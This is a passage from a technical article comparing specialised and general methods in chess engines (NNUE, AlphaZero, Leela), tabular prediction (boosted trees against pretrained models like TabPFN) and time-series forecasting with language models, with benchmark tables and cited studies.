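The scores come from an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. In the simplest version, which Peshkov describes in *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation*, the network has 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each combination of colour, type of piece and square. At most 32 are active at once, one for each piece on the board. With 64 neurons in the next layer, computing that layer from scratch takes up to 32 × 64 = 2,048 additions. But an ordinary move only switches one input off and another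 on, so the engine keeps the old totals, subtracts one set of weights and adds another, which takes 128 operations.

Stockfish uses a more elaborate version. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network in Stockfish 14 had 45,056 inputs for each side, because every input also specified the square of that side's king. A rook can therefore count for more when it stands near an exposed king. However, a king move changes all of that side's inputs, so the engine has to rebuild the totals. Each input connected to 520 neurons, so this layer alone had about 23 million weights. The network is small only in the arithmetic it needs, since an ordinary move updates the layer with about 2,000 additions and subtractions.

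These short calculations suit an ordinary processor. A graphics processor is fastest when it does thousands of similar calculations at once, but alpha-beta search often needs one position's score to determine which position to examine next. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

### From hand-written rules to a learned evaluation

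Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts had based on chess concepts. Developers adjusted it through thousands of test games. Deep Blue similarly used alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation.

Yu Nasu devised NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020 that the engine had adopted it. In 60,000 test games with equal thinking time, the network version was 93 Elo points stronger than the version with hand-written evaluation. Its better evaluation of positions more than made up for searching only half as many per second, a figure reported in Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

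The first networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations at moderate search depth. Those evaluations came from the hand-written formula, so the networks indirectly absorbed some human chess knowledge. For a time, the developers also kept the formula for positions where one side had much more material. With Stockfish 14 in 2021, they added to the training data billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing itself. They removed the hand-written formula in Stockfish 16.1. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

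### AlphaZero and Leela

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess but no human games. Its network estimates the result from a given position and assigns a probability to each legal move. Monte Carlo tree search then adds positions to a tree, usually one at a time. It favours moves that have a high probability, have scored well so far or have had few trials, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the program trains the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. It then plays more games with the improved network and trains it again.

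AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match, but the conditions were disputed. A commenter on the Lichess forum objected that the version of Stockfish was a year old, had too little memory for storing positions, and had to spend a fixed time on every move. The fixed time prevented Stockfish from using its system for deciding when to spend longer on a move, which its developers had put a lot of work into.

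Leela is a public project that recreated AlphaZero's method with computers lent by volunteers. It won two seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and early 2020. Stockfish has won all 12 seasons since, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the 2025 final, it beat Leela by 57.5 points to 42.5, a lead of about 50 Elo points under those conditions. Leela was not in the 2026 final, where Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 to 41. Reckless also uses alpha-beta search and a small network.

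The two designs are closer in strength than this series of titles suggests. In the 2026 season's Premier Division, Leela scored 50% against Stockfish, though Blass, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, discounts that result because they played few games. Stockfish beat Leela in the championship's cup final in November 2026 with five wins, four losses and 15 draws.

TCEC does not equalise compute. In the first season of 2020, Stockfish had 88 processor cores and Leela had four high-end graphics cards, which can do far more arithmetic per second than those cores. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, estimate that AlphaZero's network uses 1.77 billion operations per position. That network has 27.6 million weights, hardly more than the first layer of Stockfish 14's network, but it uses all of them for every position. Leela's newer transformer takes 12.8 billion operations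 per position. Running it on 500 million positions per second would take more than six billion billion operations per second.

This extra computation gives Leela better judgement in some positions. In one tournament game, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored its advantage at seven pawns. For more than 100 moves after that, its score stayed at a level that normally means a 99% chance of winning, but the game was drawn. Without any search, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network put the probability of a draw at 76%. Stockfish's developers have since improved its handling of fortresses by making it correct its scores using patterns found during the search.

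### A transformer that plays without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a large network could make search unnecessary. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken one processor more than 24 years. They trained a fairly standard transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates. To choose a move, it evaluates each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

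The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. One possible reason is that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and the transformer had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its input did not include earlier moves, so it could switch between several winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by using Stockfish's search to choose the move when the five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%.

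The table combines ratings from their tournament with Monroe and Chalmers' operation counts. The rating of Leela's transformer comes from 1,000 games against DeepMind's.

| System | Network evaluations per move | Operations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network only | 1 | 1.8 billion | 1777 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | about 700 billion | 2470 |
| DeepMind's transformer | about 20 | 427 billion | 2299 |
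| Leela's transformer, no search | 1 | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| Older Leela network with search | 400 | not available | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | not available | not available | 2935 |

AlphaZero with search was about 170 rating points stronger than DeepMind's transformer and used less than twice as much compute per move. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by nearly 700 points, so a moderately sized network with search made better use of compute than a network ten times its size without it. Ruoss and colleagues built the transformer to study whether a network could imitate search, not to build a competitive engine, and they call their models impractically slow.

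Leela's transformer slightly outperformed DeepMind's with about a thirtieth of the compute. Monroe and Chalmers credit changes designed for chess, especially in how the network represents the relation between two squares. Language models often favour nearby words, but a bishop can matter more to a distant square on its diagonal than to the square beside it. Leela's transformer therefore learns a separate relation for every pair of squares. In a test with a small network, this improved the choice of moves by slightly more than a doubling of the network's size would have.

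A doubling accounts for only a small part of a thirtyfold reduction. Most of the rest comes from running the network once per position instead of once per legal move, which is a reduction of about twentyfold. The two networks were also trained on different games. The new representation contains no chess rules. It replaces an assumption borrowed from language with something more flexible, so it is doubtful that it counts as specialisation.

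### General language models

Language models have improved quickly at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only model tested that was rated above the average chess.com user. By October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The median grandmaster has 2730 on the same scale. The two models' ratings are based on only 32 games each.

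chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes newer models. Each model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, and has no time limit. It forfeits the game if it tries an illegal move twice in a row. The words in brackets give the reasoning effort.

| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
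| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | $0.04 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gets only 1587 on this list, almost 500 points less than in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, so test conditions clearly matter. General ability is also a poor guide to chess strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023 that doesn't reason before it answers, is rated above many models that are far better at almost everything else.

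Developers don't publish the size of their leading language models, so the compute these models use per move is uncertain. A model that applies 100 billion weights to each token and writes 1,000 tokens before moving would use about 2 × 10^14 operations. That is hundreds of times as much as DeepMind's chess transformer uses and thousands of times as much as one pass through Leela's network. Stockfish, by contrast, runs on a phone, and Lichess offers it in a web browser.

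Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, a hybrid that connects Leela's network to a general language model with three billion weights. QUEEN explains its moves in English and reached a rating of 2697, well above the much larger general models. After the first round of training, it was rated 1782. A version that received a written description of the board in place of Leela's network was rated 514, the same as a model that lost every game. QUEEN's chess skill therefore came largely from the specialised network. Leela's network still plays better without the language model.

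### Whether Stockfish is an exception to the bitter lesson

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) presents Stockfish as a limit to the lesson. On this account, Leela is the true example of a general method, because it learned by playing itself on an enormous scale. Stockfish's developers then borrowed Leela's techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller and put it into a conventional chess program, which beat Leela "overnight". Breunig recommends using large general methods to find what works, then building focused programs that run efficiently.

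Some details of this history are wrong or exaggerated. Stockfish had already regained the TCEC title from Leela in July 2020, a month before it adopted NNUE, by 53.5 points to 46.5. It won the next season, using NNUE, by 54.5 to 45.5. Both engines improved between the two matches, so the scores don't measure what NNUE contributed, but they don't show a sudden rout. The weight counts above also suggest that the networks differ much more in computation per position than in size.

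A defender of Sutton can also point out that Stockfish combines search and learning, the two methods his essay favours. Its developers threw away human knowledge about how to judge a position, which Breunig agrees had been holding the engine back. Peshkov reports that a network with only 64 neurons beat the full hand-written evaluation, and if so, even so small a learned network was enough to replace decades of expert work.

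Stockfish also depends on large-scale learning. Monroe and Chalmers' training set for Leela contained about 100 billion positions from self-play, and the program that played those games examined 600 positions for each move, or roughly 60 trillion network evaluations in total. Stockfish's network learns from Leela data on a similar scale, so most of the compute behind it went into Leela. Someone who analyses games with Stockfish on a laptop doesn't have to repeat that computation.

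Breunig's case is stronger for the rest of the engine. Alpha-beta search works for any two-player game in which both players can see everything, but Stockfish's developers have spent many years fitting to chess its rules for ordering moves, shortening searches and dividing up its time. The network's inputs are also specific to chess, and its fast updates depend on each move changing only a few pieces. These features let the engine examine more useful positions before its time runs out. Better software let Stockfish 17 analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at about the same quality, a compute multiplier of at least six.

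Each part's contribution is harder to determine because the developers usually report the gain for a whole release. Stockfish 18, for example, was up to 46 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, but it combined new network inputs that directly identify threatened pieces with changes to the search and training. A larger network could work out the threats from the placement of the pieces, but it would take longer to evaluate each position.

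In version 16.1, the developers added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. They removed it in version 19 because it had weakened the engine's play in some of those positions. In version 19, they also cut redundant threat inputs and added new inputs for pairs of pawns.

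## Tables of data: boosted decision trees against pretrained models

In chess, a fast specialised engine incorporated what a more general program had learned and kept its lead, but with tables of data the general method is now ahead. Each row of such a table is a case, such as a customer or a patient, and each column records one fact about it. The task is to predict one column, the target, from the others, for example whether a borrower will repay or when a machine will fail. For years the best method was to train a set of decision trees on each table separately. Pretrained models, which handle a new table without further training, now do better on most tables with up to 100,000 rows.

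### How boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres, and gives every row in the same final group the same prediction. Because one small tree predicts crudely, gradient boosting builds many in sequence and trains each new tree on the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose a program has to learn the monthly rents of four flats. It starts by predicting the average, 1,000, for all of them, so flats A to D have errors of −420, −300, +120 and +600. To keep the example small, each tree makes a single split. The program tries every possible split on every column and keeps the one that reduces the squared errors most. Here that split separates the small flats, A and B, from the large ones, C and D. The average error is −360 for the small flats and +360 for the large ones. The program adds only half of each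 average to its predictions, because smaller steps make it less likely to fit noise in the data.

The remaining errors are −240, −120, −60 and +420. The best split is now whether a flat has a balcony, so the second tree adds half of −140 to the predictions for the flats without one and half of +420 to the prediction for flat D.

| Flat | Area (m²) | Balcony | Actual rent | First prediction | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
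|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | no | 580 | 1,000 | 820 | 750 |
| B | 40 | no | 700 | 1,000 | 820 | 750 |
| C | 90 | no | 1,120 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 1,110 |
| D | 80 | yes | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 1,390 |

The average size of the error falls from 360 to 210 and then to 110. Real systems, the best known of which are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, build hundreds of trees, each with several levels of splits. With 300 trees, each six levels deep, a prediction takes at most 1,800 comparisons and 300 additions.

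This procedure suits tables because each split uses one column and depends only on the order of its values. Measuring the flats in square feet, or taking the logarithm of their area, would give the same groups. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) says that such splits reliably handle missing entries, irregular scales and a mixture of numbers and categories. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) adds that trees train quickly, tolerate noise and can follow targets that change sharply with small changes in the input. Convolutional networks mainly assume that neighbouring inputs are related, which does not help here because the order of the columns is usually arbitrary.

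### Why neural networks were behind in 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets from varied fields. Both kinds of method depend on settings chosen before training, so a comparison can easily favour whichever one the researchers tuned more carefully. Grinsztajn and colleagues used 20,000 hours of computing to search for good settings for each method. Trees still won on tables with about 10,000 rows, even before counting their faster training.

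To find out why, they altered the data and measured how the gap changed. Smoothing the targets in the training data hurt the trees a good deal and the networks hardly at all, which suggests that networks tend towards smooth functions and miss the irregular patterns that trees can follow. Removing uninformative columns brought plain networks closer to the trees, and adding random columns widened the gap.

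The last experiment randomly rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures such as 0.8 times age plus 0.6 times income, and the networks then outperformed the trees. A plain network learns equally well from the original columns and from such mixtures, whereas a tree benefits from age and income each having a separate meaning. Ignoring rotations can help a network that predicts the forces between atoms, but with tables it loses useful information.

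All three explanations concern networks trained from scratch on a single table. Léo Grinsztajn and Gaël Varoquaux, who wrote the study with a third researcher, later helped build pretrained models that avoid this restriction. Grinsztajn worked on TabPFN and Varoquaux on TabICL.

### Pretraining on invented tables

TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. For each table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, in which one quantity might influence two others that together influence a fourth. The program attaches a random function and some noise to each link, generates the rows, and picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the target. The transformer receives the whole table with some of the target values hidden, and training adjusts its weights to predict the hidden values.

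After pretraining, the network's weights stay fixed, and a new table requires no search for settings. To predict the rent of a flat, a user supplies its details along with data on flats whose rents are known, and the network returns a prediction in a single pass. This is called in-context learning, or learning a task from examples supplied with the query.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a competing set of models, sets out the theory behind this. Let D be the labelled rows, x the new row, y its unknown target and φ a process that could have generated the table. The best possible prediction averages over all the processes the inventing program can produce:

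p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

The average weights each process by its probability given the labelled rows. Suppose only two processes could have produced a table of loans, and a new applicant has a 90% chance of repaying under the first and a 40% chance under the second. If the labelled rows make the first process four times as probable as the second, the best prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Nobody can calculate this average for a realistic range of processes, but a network that learns to minimise its error on invented tables approximates it. The approximation is better the more closely real tables resemble the invented ones.

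The main obstacle was table size. In a transformer, every labelled row interacts with every other, so doubling the rows roughly quadruples that part of the computation. The second version of TabPFN repeated this computation for each column. TabICL avoids the repetition by first compressing each row into a single list of numbers, an idea TabPFN then adopted. Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the first version handled 1,000 rows of clean numbers, the second handled 10,000 rows with categories and missing values, and TabPFN-3 handles a million rows. The company also lets users process the labelled rows once and store the result, so that later queries need much less computation.

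### Where the human knowledge went

A pretrained model of this kind is general in that the same weights can predict rents, loan defaults and disease without an expert making choices for each case. Boosted trees can also learn from any table, but they must be trained from scratch on each one, and someone usually has to tune them. In this respect the shift to pretrained models looks like the bitter lesson, because developers use a large amount of compute once to replace skilled work that practitioners used to repeat for every dataset.

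These models still depend on human knowledge, because people decide which graphs, functions and kinds of noise the program uses to invent tables. TabICL's developers included functions made of decision trees, which produce the abrupt steps that boosted trees model well. An assumption once built into the learning algorithm is now partly built into the training data. Prior Labs tuned the invented tables for *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) towards wide tables, columns with many categories and grouped rows, all cases in which earlier versions had done badly.

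These choices matter a great deal for some tasks. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) kept TabICLv2's architecture and improved only the invented tables. It gave them more varied functions and more realistic categories, and stopped distorting the numerical targets after generating them. The model's rating rose by 228 Elo points for predicting numbers, but by only 12 for predicting categories. Training took about 3,000 GPU-hours, so a small group with good ideas about data can still compete.

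*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the best reason to think the design of the invented tables matters less than this suggests. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on one real table of facts about colleges, predicting different columns each time. On unrelated tables, it did nearly as well as a random forest, a method that averages many independently trained trees. Another model, pretrained only on the pixel values of handwritten digits, made good predictions of Californian house prices. The number of different prediction tasks mattered most. Models pretrained on five tasks did little better than guessing, while those pretrained on tens of thousands did well.

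The average over processes can't easily explain this, since handwritten digits are nothing like the housing market. Shaheen and colleagues propose that the models learn a general procedure for finding the labelled rows most similar to the new one and combining their targets. They could learn this from almost any sufficiently varied collection of tasks. But a random forest is now a modest standard, and the best models do far better. Variety alone seems to produce a competent model, and careful design of the tables accounts for some of the remaining gap in performance.

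Designers have also changed the architecture to correct particular weaknesses. Neuralk-AI built a test in which the category depends on whether sin(50x) is positive, so it flips rapidly as x increases. Deliberate noise limits even a perfect classifier to 94.5%. TabICLv2 scored 50%, no better than guessing, so pretraining had not removed the preference for smooth functions that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022. Neuralk-AI's own Seldon model scored 91.7%. Like TabFM and TabPFN-3.5, it first passes each number through sine and cosine functions of many frequencies, which makes small differences between values easier to detect.

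Tabular data is a counterexample to Sutton's dismissal of synthetic data. TabPFN-3, TabFM and Seldon were trained entirely on synthetic tables, and all three rank above TabDPT, which was trained on real ones. A defender of Sutton could answer that none of these models generates its own training tasks or learns from experience, and that their progress still depends on people noticing what is missing.

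### Language models given rows as text

TabPFN is more specialised than a language model. It accepts only tables, and its architecture reflects the fact that row order carries no information. A more general approach is to write each row as a sentence and have a language model predict the missing value. TabLLM (Hegselmann et al., 2023) does this, and it was most competitive with boosted trees when there were very few labelled rows.

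This is because column names have meanings. A language model's training text links age and high blood pressure with heart disease, so the model can make a reasonable guess about a patient without any labelled cases. TabPFN can't use the names, because its training tables had none. With thousands of labelled rows, though, a model can learn the relation between age and disease from the data, so the prior knowledge adds little. Tables also take many tokens to write as text. If each cell takes five tokens, a table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns takes a million.

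Language models may be more useful for preparing a table than for predicting from it. Kong and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write code that created new columns for each dataset, the kind of feature engineering that human experts used to do for boosted trees. TabFM, the pretrained model from Google Research that made the predictions, stayed unchanged, but its rating rose from 1,769 to 1,941 for predicting categories and from 2,055 to 2,392 for predicting numbers. The datasets are public, so Gemini may have encountered some of them, and advice on how to handle them, during training.

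### How far ahead the pretrained models are

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that most developers now use. It ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each test on a portion of a dataset counts as a game, and the method with the lower error wins. At the benchmark's launch in June 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders, and pretrained models excelled on the smaller datasets. Conventional networks had caught up with the trees when researchers gave them plenty of time for tuning and averaged several versions.

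TabArena tests methods on randomly chosen rows, which is realistic for only some uses. It suits an investigator checking last year's payments for fraud, because the labelled cases come from the same period. But a bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to use past payments to predict which future ones are fraudulent, and a random test would make its model look better than it is. The realistic test here is a temporal split, in which the test payments come later than the training payments. Similarly, a model for a new hospital should be tested on patients from hospitals that were absent from its training data, which is called a grouped split.

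Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, therefore built BeyondArena. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, many with temporal or grouped splits and some with up to a million training rows. In June 2026 they compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones. They tried 25 settings for each conventional model and combined the best versions, but did not tune the pretrained models. The pretrained models were clearly better on half of the datasets, equalled the best conventional model on another 20%, and were clearly worse on 42 datasets (about 30%).

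Tables with more than 100,000 rows and grouped splits caused most of these losses. The pretrained models also appeared weak on temporal splits, but 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once Purucker and colleagues allowed for size, time order made no significant difference. Two of the pretrained models did not run on the largest tables, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest there. That only partly explains the poor results on those tables, because TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 did run on them and still fell far behind.

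By September, the gap had narrowed. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned conventional networks remained ahead on grouped, temporal and large datasets. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best of those networks on grouped and temporal splits. Some of the improvement on grouped data may come from the column that identifies the group, which Prior Labs kept for its models. BeyondArena normally removes this column when each row has its own target value, and the earlier TabPFN-2.6 did much better when Purucker and colleagues kept it.

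Cheng and colleagues published the October 2026 standings on both benchmarks. The conventional models in the table are tuned and combined versions. Ratings are comparable only within a column, because 1,000 points is the rating of an untuned random forest on TabArena but of an untuned XGBoost on BeyondArena.

| Model | Kind | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained | 1,957 | 1,429 |
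| LimiX-2 | pretrained | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabFM | pretrained | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| TabICLv2 | pretrained | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP | network trained on each table | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,172 |

On these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM in about 93% of TabArena's tests, but CatBoost in only about three quarters of BeyondArena's. The best tree-based entry ranked 25th of 99 on TabArena. RealMLP is ahead of the trees on both benchmarks, so the 2022 conclusion no longer holds even for networks without pretraining.

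Neuralk-AI published newer TabArena figures on 16 November. An updated LimiX-2 led with 1,998 points, Kumo-Tabular had 1,971, and Seldon was fourth of 109 entries with 1,904. The margins of error overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. Seldon-Mini ranked seventh with an eighth of Seldon's weights, so more compute per model does not fully explain the rankings.

Almost everyone who publishes these numbers has a stake in the results. Purucker and colleagues disclose that two of TabArena's four maintainers work for Prior Labs and that another helped write both TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Nvidia bought Kumo AI, which develops Kumo-Tabular, in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI, a predictive AI startup* (2026). Kong and colleagues put TabFM first among pretrained models but did not compare it with Kumo-Tabular, LimiX-2 or TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs announced in September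 that TabPFN-3.5 led TabArena, but by October the model was fourth.

The maintainers' ties do not seem to have distorted the main result. The code and data are public, and two rival developers' models rank above Prior Labs' own. A subtler risk is that dozens of teams now design their invented tables and architectures with the same 51 datasets in mind. BeyondArena offers some protection because it is newer and broader, and the pretrained models' lead is smaller there. Licences also restrict the use of some models in products. Seldon's weights are free only for non-commercial research and evaluation, and TabPFN-3's licence covers research and internal evaluation.

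### A fraud check in two milliseconds

When a system has to answer quickly, latency (the time between a query and its answer) matters as well as accuracy. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraud check that must respond in under 2 milliseconds (ms). The paper compares pretrained models with boosted trees on 153 datasets in which the target is a category.

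The measure of accuracy is AUC. For a yes-or-no target such as fraud, it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Each distilled model in this table learned from TabICLv2's predictions.

| Model | Hardware | Time (ms) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | GPU | 151 | 0.908 |
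| TabPFN-2.6 | GPU | 327 | 0.902 |
| CatBoost | one processor core | 1.2 | 0.876 |
| XGBoost | one processor core | 3.8 | 0.872 |
| XGBoost, distilled | one processor core | 1.9 | 0.882 |
| CatBoost, distilled | one processor core | 2.7 | 0.882 |
| Small network, distilled | one processor core | 1.5 | 0.842 |

TabICLv2 is the most accurate model in the table, but it takes about 75 times as long as the limit allows. Ordinary CatBoost and the distilled XGBoost both meet the limit. The distilled XGBoost is more accurate than CatBoost by 0.006, which is only about a fifth of TabICLv2's 0.032 lead over CatBoost.

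The times exaggerate the difference in running cost, because Tanna and colleagues timed the pretrained models on batches of rows, and a GPU can process many payments in the same 151 ms. Recent versions of TabPFN can also store the processed training rows, which would shorten the wait. But Prior Labs promises answers in well under a second, a much looser limit than 2 ms. Latency hardly matters for a bank that scores a million payments overnight, and the bank may be able to afford the large model.

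Distillation is harder when the large model uses in-context learning. Normally the large model labels the training rows with probabilities, and the small one learns to reproduce them. A 70% probability that a payment is honest is more informative than the label "honest" because it marks the payment as a borderline case. But TabICLv2 needs the training rows and their true labels as context. When it scores one of those rows, its context already contains the answer, so it gives the true label a probability above 99.9%. The small model therefore learns nothing beyond what was in the original labels.

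Tanna and colleagues solve the problem with out-of-fold labelling. They divide the training rows into five parts and have the large model predict label probabilities for each part, using the other four as context. The model therefore never has access to the true label of a row it is labelling. The small model then trains on a mixture of these probabilities and the true labels. Using three or ten parts instead of five made no noticeable difference.

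The gain varies across datasets. The distilled XGBoost beat CatBoost on only 51% of them, but its average win (0.021) was about twice its average loss (0.010). Its average gain was 0.011 on tables with up to 21 columns and just 0.001 on wider ones. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, CatBoost scored 0.978, TabICLv2 0.972 and the distilled model 0.950. A small model usually has the large one's weaknesses as well as its own. Orion-MSP, a pretrained model from Tanna and colleagues' own laboratory, was barely better than CatBoost, and the XGBoost distilled from it beat CatBoost on only 23% of the datasets.

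The type of small model also matters. Distilled networks were worse than ordinary CatBoost on most datasets. In a side test on five small tables, a network scored 0.863 when trained on the true labels alone and 0.829 when it also used the large model's probabilities. The same approach raised the score of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, from 0.872 to 0.882. Boosted trees thus remain useful for running a pretrained model's predictions with little compute. Prior Labs offers a similar service, which, according to its *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report*, converts the model into a small network or a set of trees while preserving most of its accuracy.

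The advantage over CatBoost is less certain than the averages suggest. Tanna and colleagues call their CatBoost baseline tuned, but they used the same settings for every dataset, and careful tuning could well gain 0.006. They also ran each experiment only once. The most serious problem for fraud detection is that they tested on rows from the same period as the training data, whereas a live system has to classify payments made after training, by people who may have changed their methods. A bank would have to repeat the comparison on later payments to tell whether the distilled trees are worth the extra work.

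## Time-series forecasting: what a language model adds

Time order matters in only some tasks that use tables of data, but it is central to forecasting. A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly electricity use, and a forecaster has to continue the list. Language models also continue sequences, so researchers began adapting them to forecasting, hoping that the models' skill with the order of words would carry over to numbers.

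### What forecasting methods assume

The simplest forecasting method, called naive, repeats the last value. Seasonal naive repeats the last full cycle, so it predicts that next July will be like last July. Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, and gives recent measurements more weight. ARIMA predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after subtracting earlier values to remove a trend or seasonal pattern. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models have a handful of parameters, which software fits to one series at a time.

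Many neural forecasters are also built on the assumption that consecutive values should be grouped. They split the series into blocks of consecutive values, called patches, and treat each patch as one token. With 32 values per patch, a history of 512 values becomes 16 tokens. Because a transformer relates each token to every token, including itself, the number of pairs falls from 262,144 to 256.

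MASE, a common error measure, divides a forecast's average error by that of a naive or seasonal naive rule on the past data. If the seasonal naive rule missed a shop's past monthly sales by 20 units on average and a new forecast misses by 15, the new forecast's MASE is 0.75.

### Forecasting with and without the language model

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular forecasters that contain a language model. Time-LLM uses a version of LLaMA with about 6.6 billion weights. It cuts the series into patches and represents each patch as a mixture of LLaMA's word vectors. It then adds a description of the series' basic statistics, passes everything through LLaMA without changing the weights, and turns the output into a forecast with one linear layer. OneFitsAll feeds patches to the older and smaller GPT-2 and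 retrains only a few of its parts. CALF also uses GPT-2, but treats each measured variable as a token and trains small matrices added inside the language model.

Tan and colleagues built three simpler versions of each forecaster. In one, they removed the language model, so the encoded series went straight to the final layer. In the other two, they replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, starting from random weights. They compared the versions on thirteen datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather, flu cases and cash withdrawals, using two error measures for each.

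In all 26 comparisons, at least one simpler version beat Time-LLM. The same was true in 22 comparisons for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. This count favours the simpler versions because they had three chances to win each comparison. But one version alone, which replaced LLaMA with a single transformer block, lowered the mean absolute error on ten of the thirteen datasets and left it unchanged on one.

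A more serious doubt is that Tan and colleagues, running Time-LLM's original code, got higher squared errors than its developers had published. By the published figures, Time-LLM beats the best simpler version on six of the eight datasets they cover. Using the published figures for CALF and OneFitsAll makes little difference to the conclusion.

The time saved depends heavily on the forecaster. This table gives training times on the weather data and the average slowdown in inference compared with the simpler versions.

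| Forecaster | Weights | Training with language model (minutes) | Training without it (minutes) | Inference slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6.6 billion | 3,003 | 1.9 | 28.2 times |
| OneFitsAll | 86 million | 152 | 16 | 2.3 times |
| CALF | 180 million | 12 | 2.3 | 1.2 times |

Only Time-LLM's training time fell more than a thousandfold.

To isolate the effect of learning from text, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's architecture and replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones. They compared four versions on eight datasets, again with two error measures. The version that started from random weights and trained all of them on the series was best in 8 of the 16 comparisons, against 3 for the original CALF. When they froze GPT-2 completely, the weights learned from text beat random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, but by at most about 3%. Learning from text therefore made GPT-2 slightly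 more useful for forecasting, but training on the series made up for its absence.

If the language models' ability to process sequences were helping, shuffling the input should have raised their error more than that of the simpler versions. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, shuffling all the values raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its simpler versions by 50% to 56%. Shuffling did affect Time-LLM more on a small set of weekly flu figures, but the other two forecasters showed no consistent difference. Language models also didn't help when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM performed about as well as the version without a language model, and CALF did worse than its counterpart in 12 of 14 comparisons.

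These experiments are good evidence that the three forecasters did not need their language models, but weaker evidence about language models in general. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, warns that removing a language model while also changing the tuning amounts to testing a different system, and Tan and colleagues did adjust the learning rate or batch size for some simpler versions. GPT-2 and LLaMA are also small by current standards, and they received almost only numbers. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a larger model could reason about a series, use news about coming events or write forecasting code.

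### Pretraining on time series

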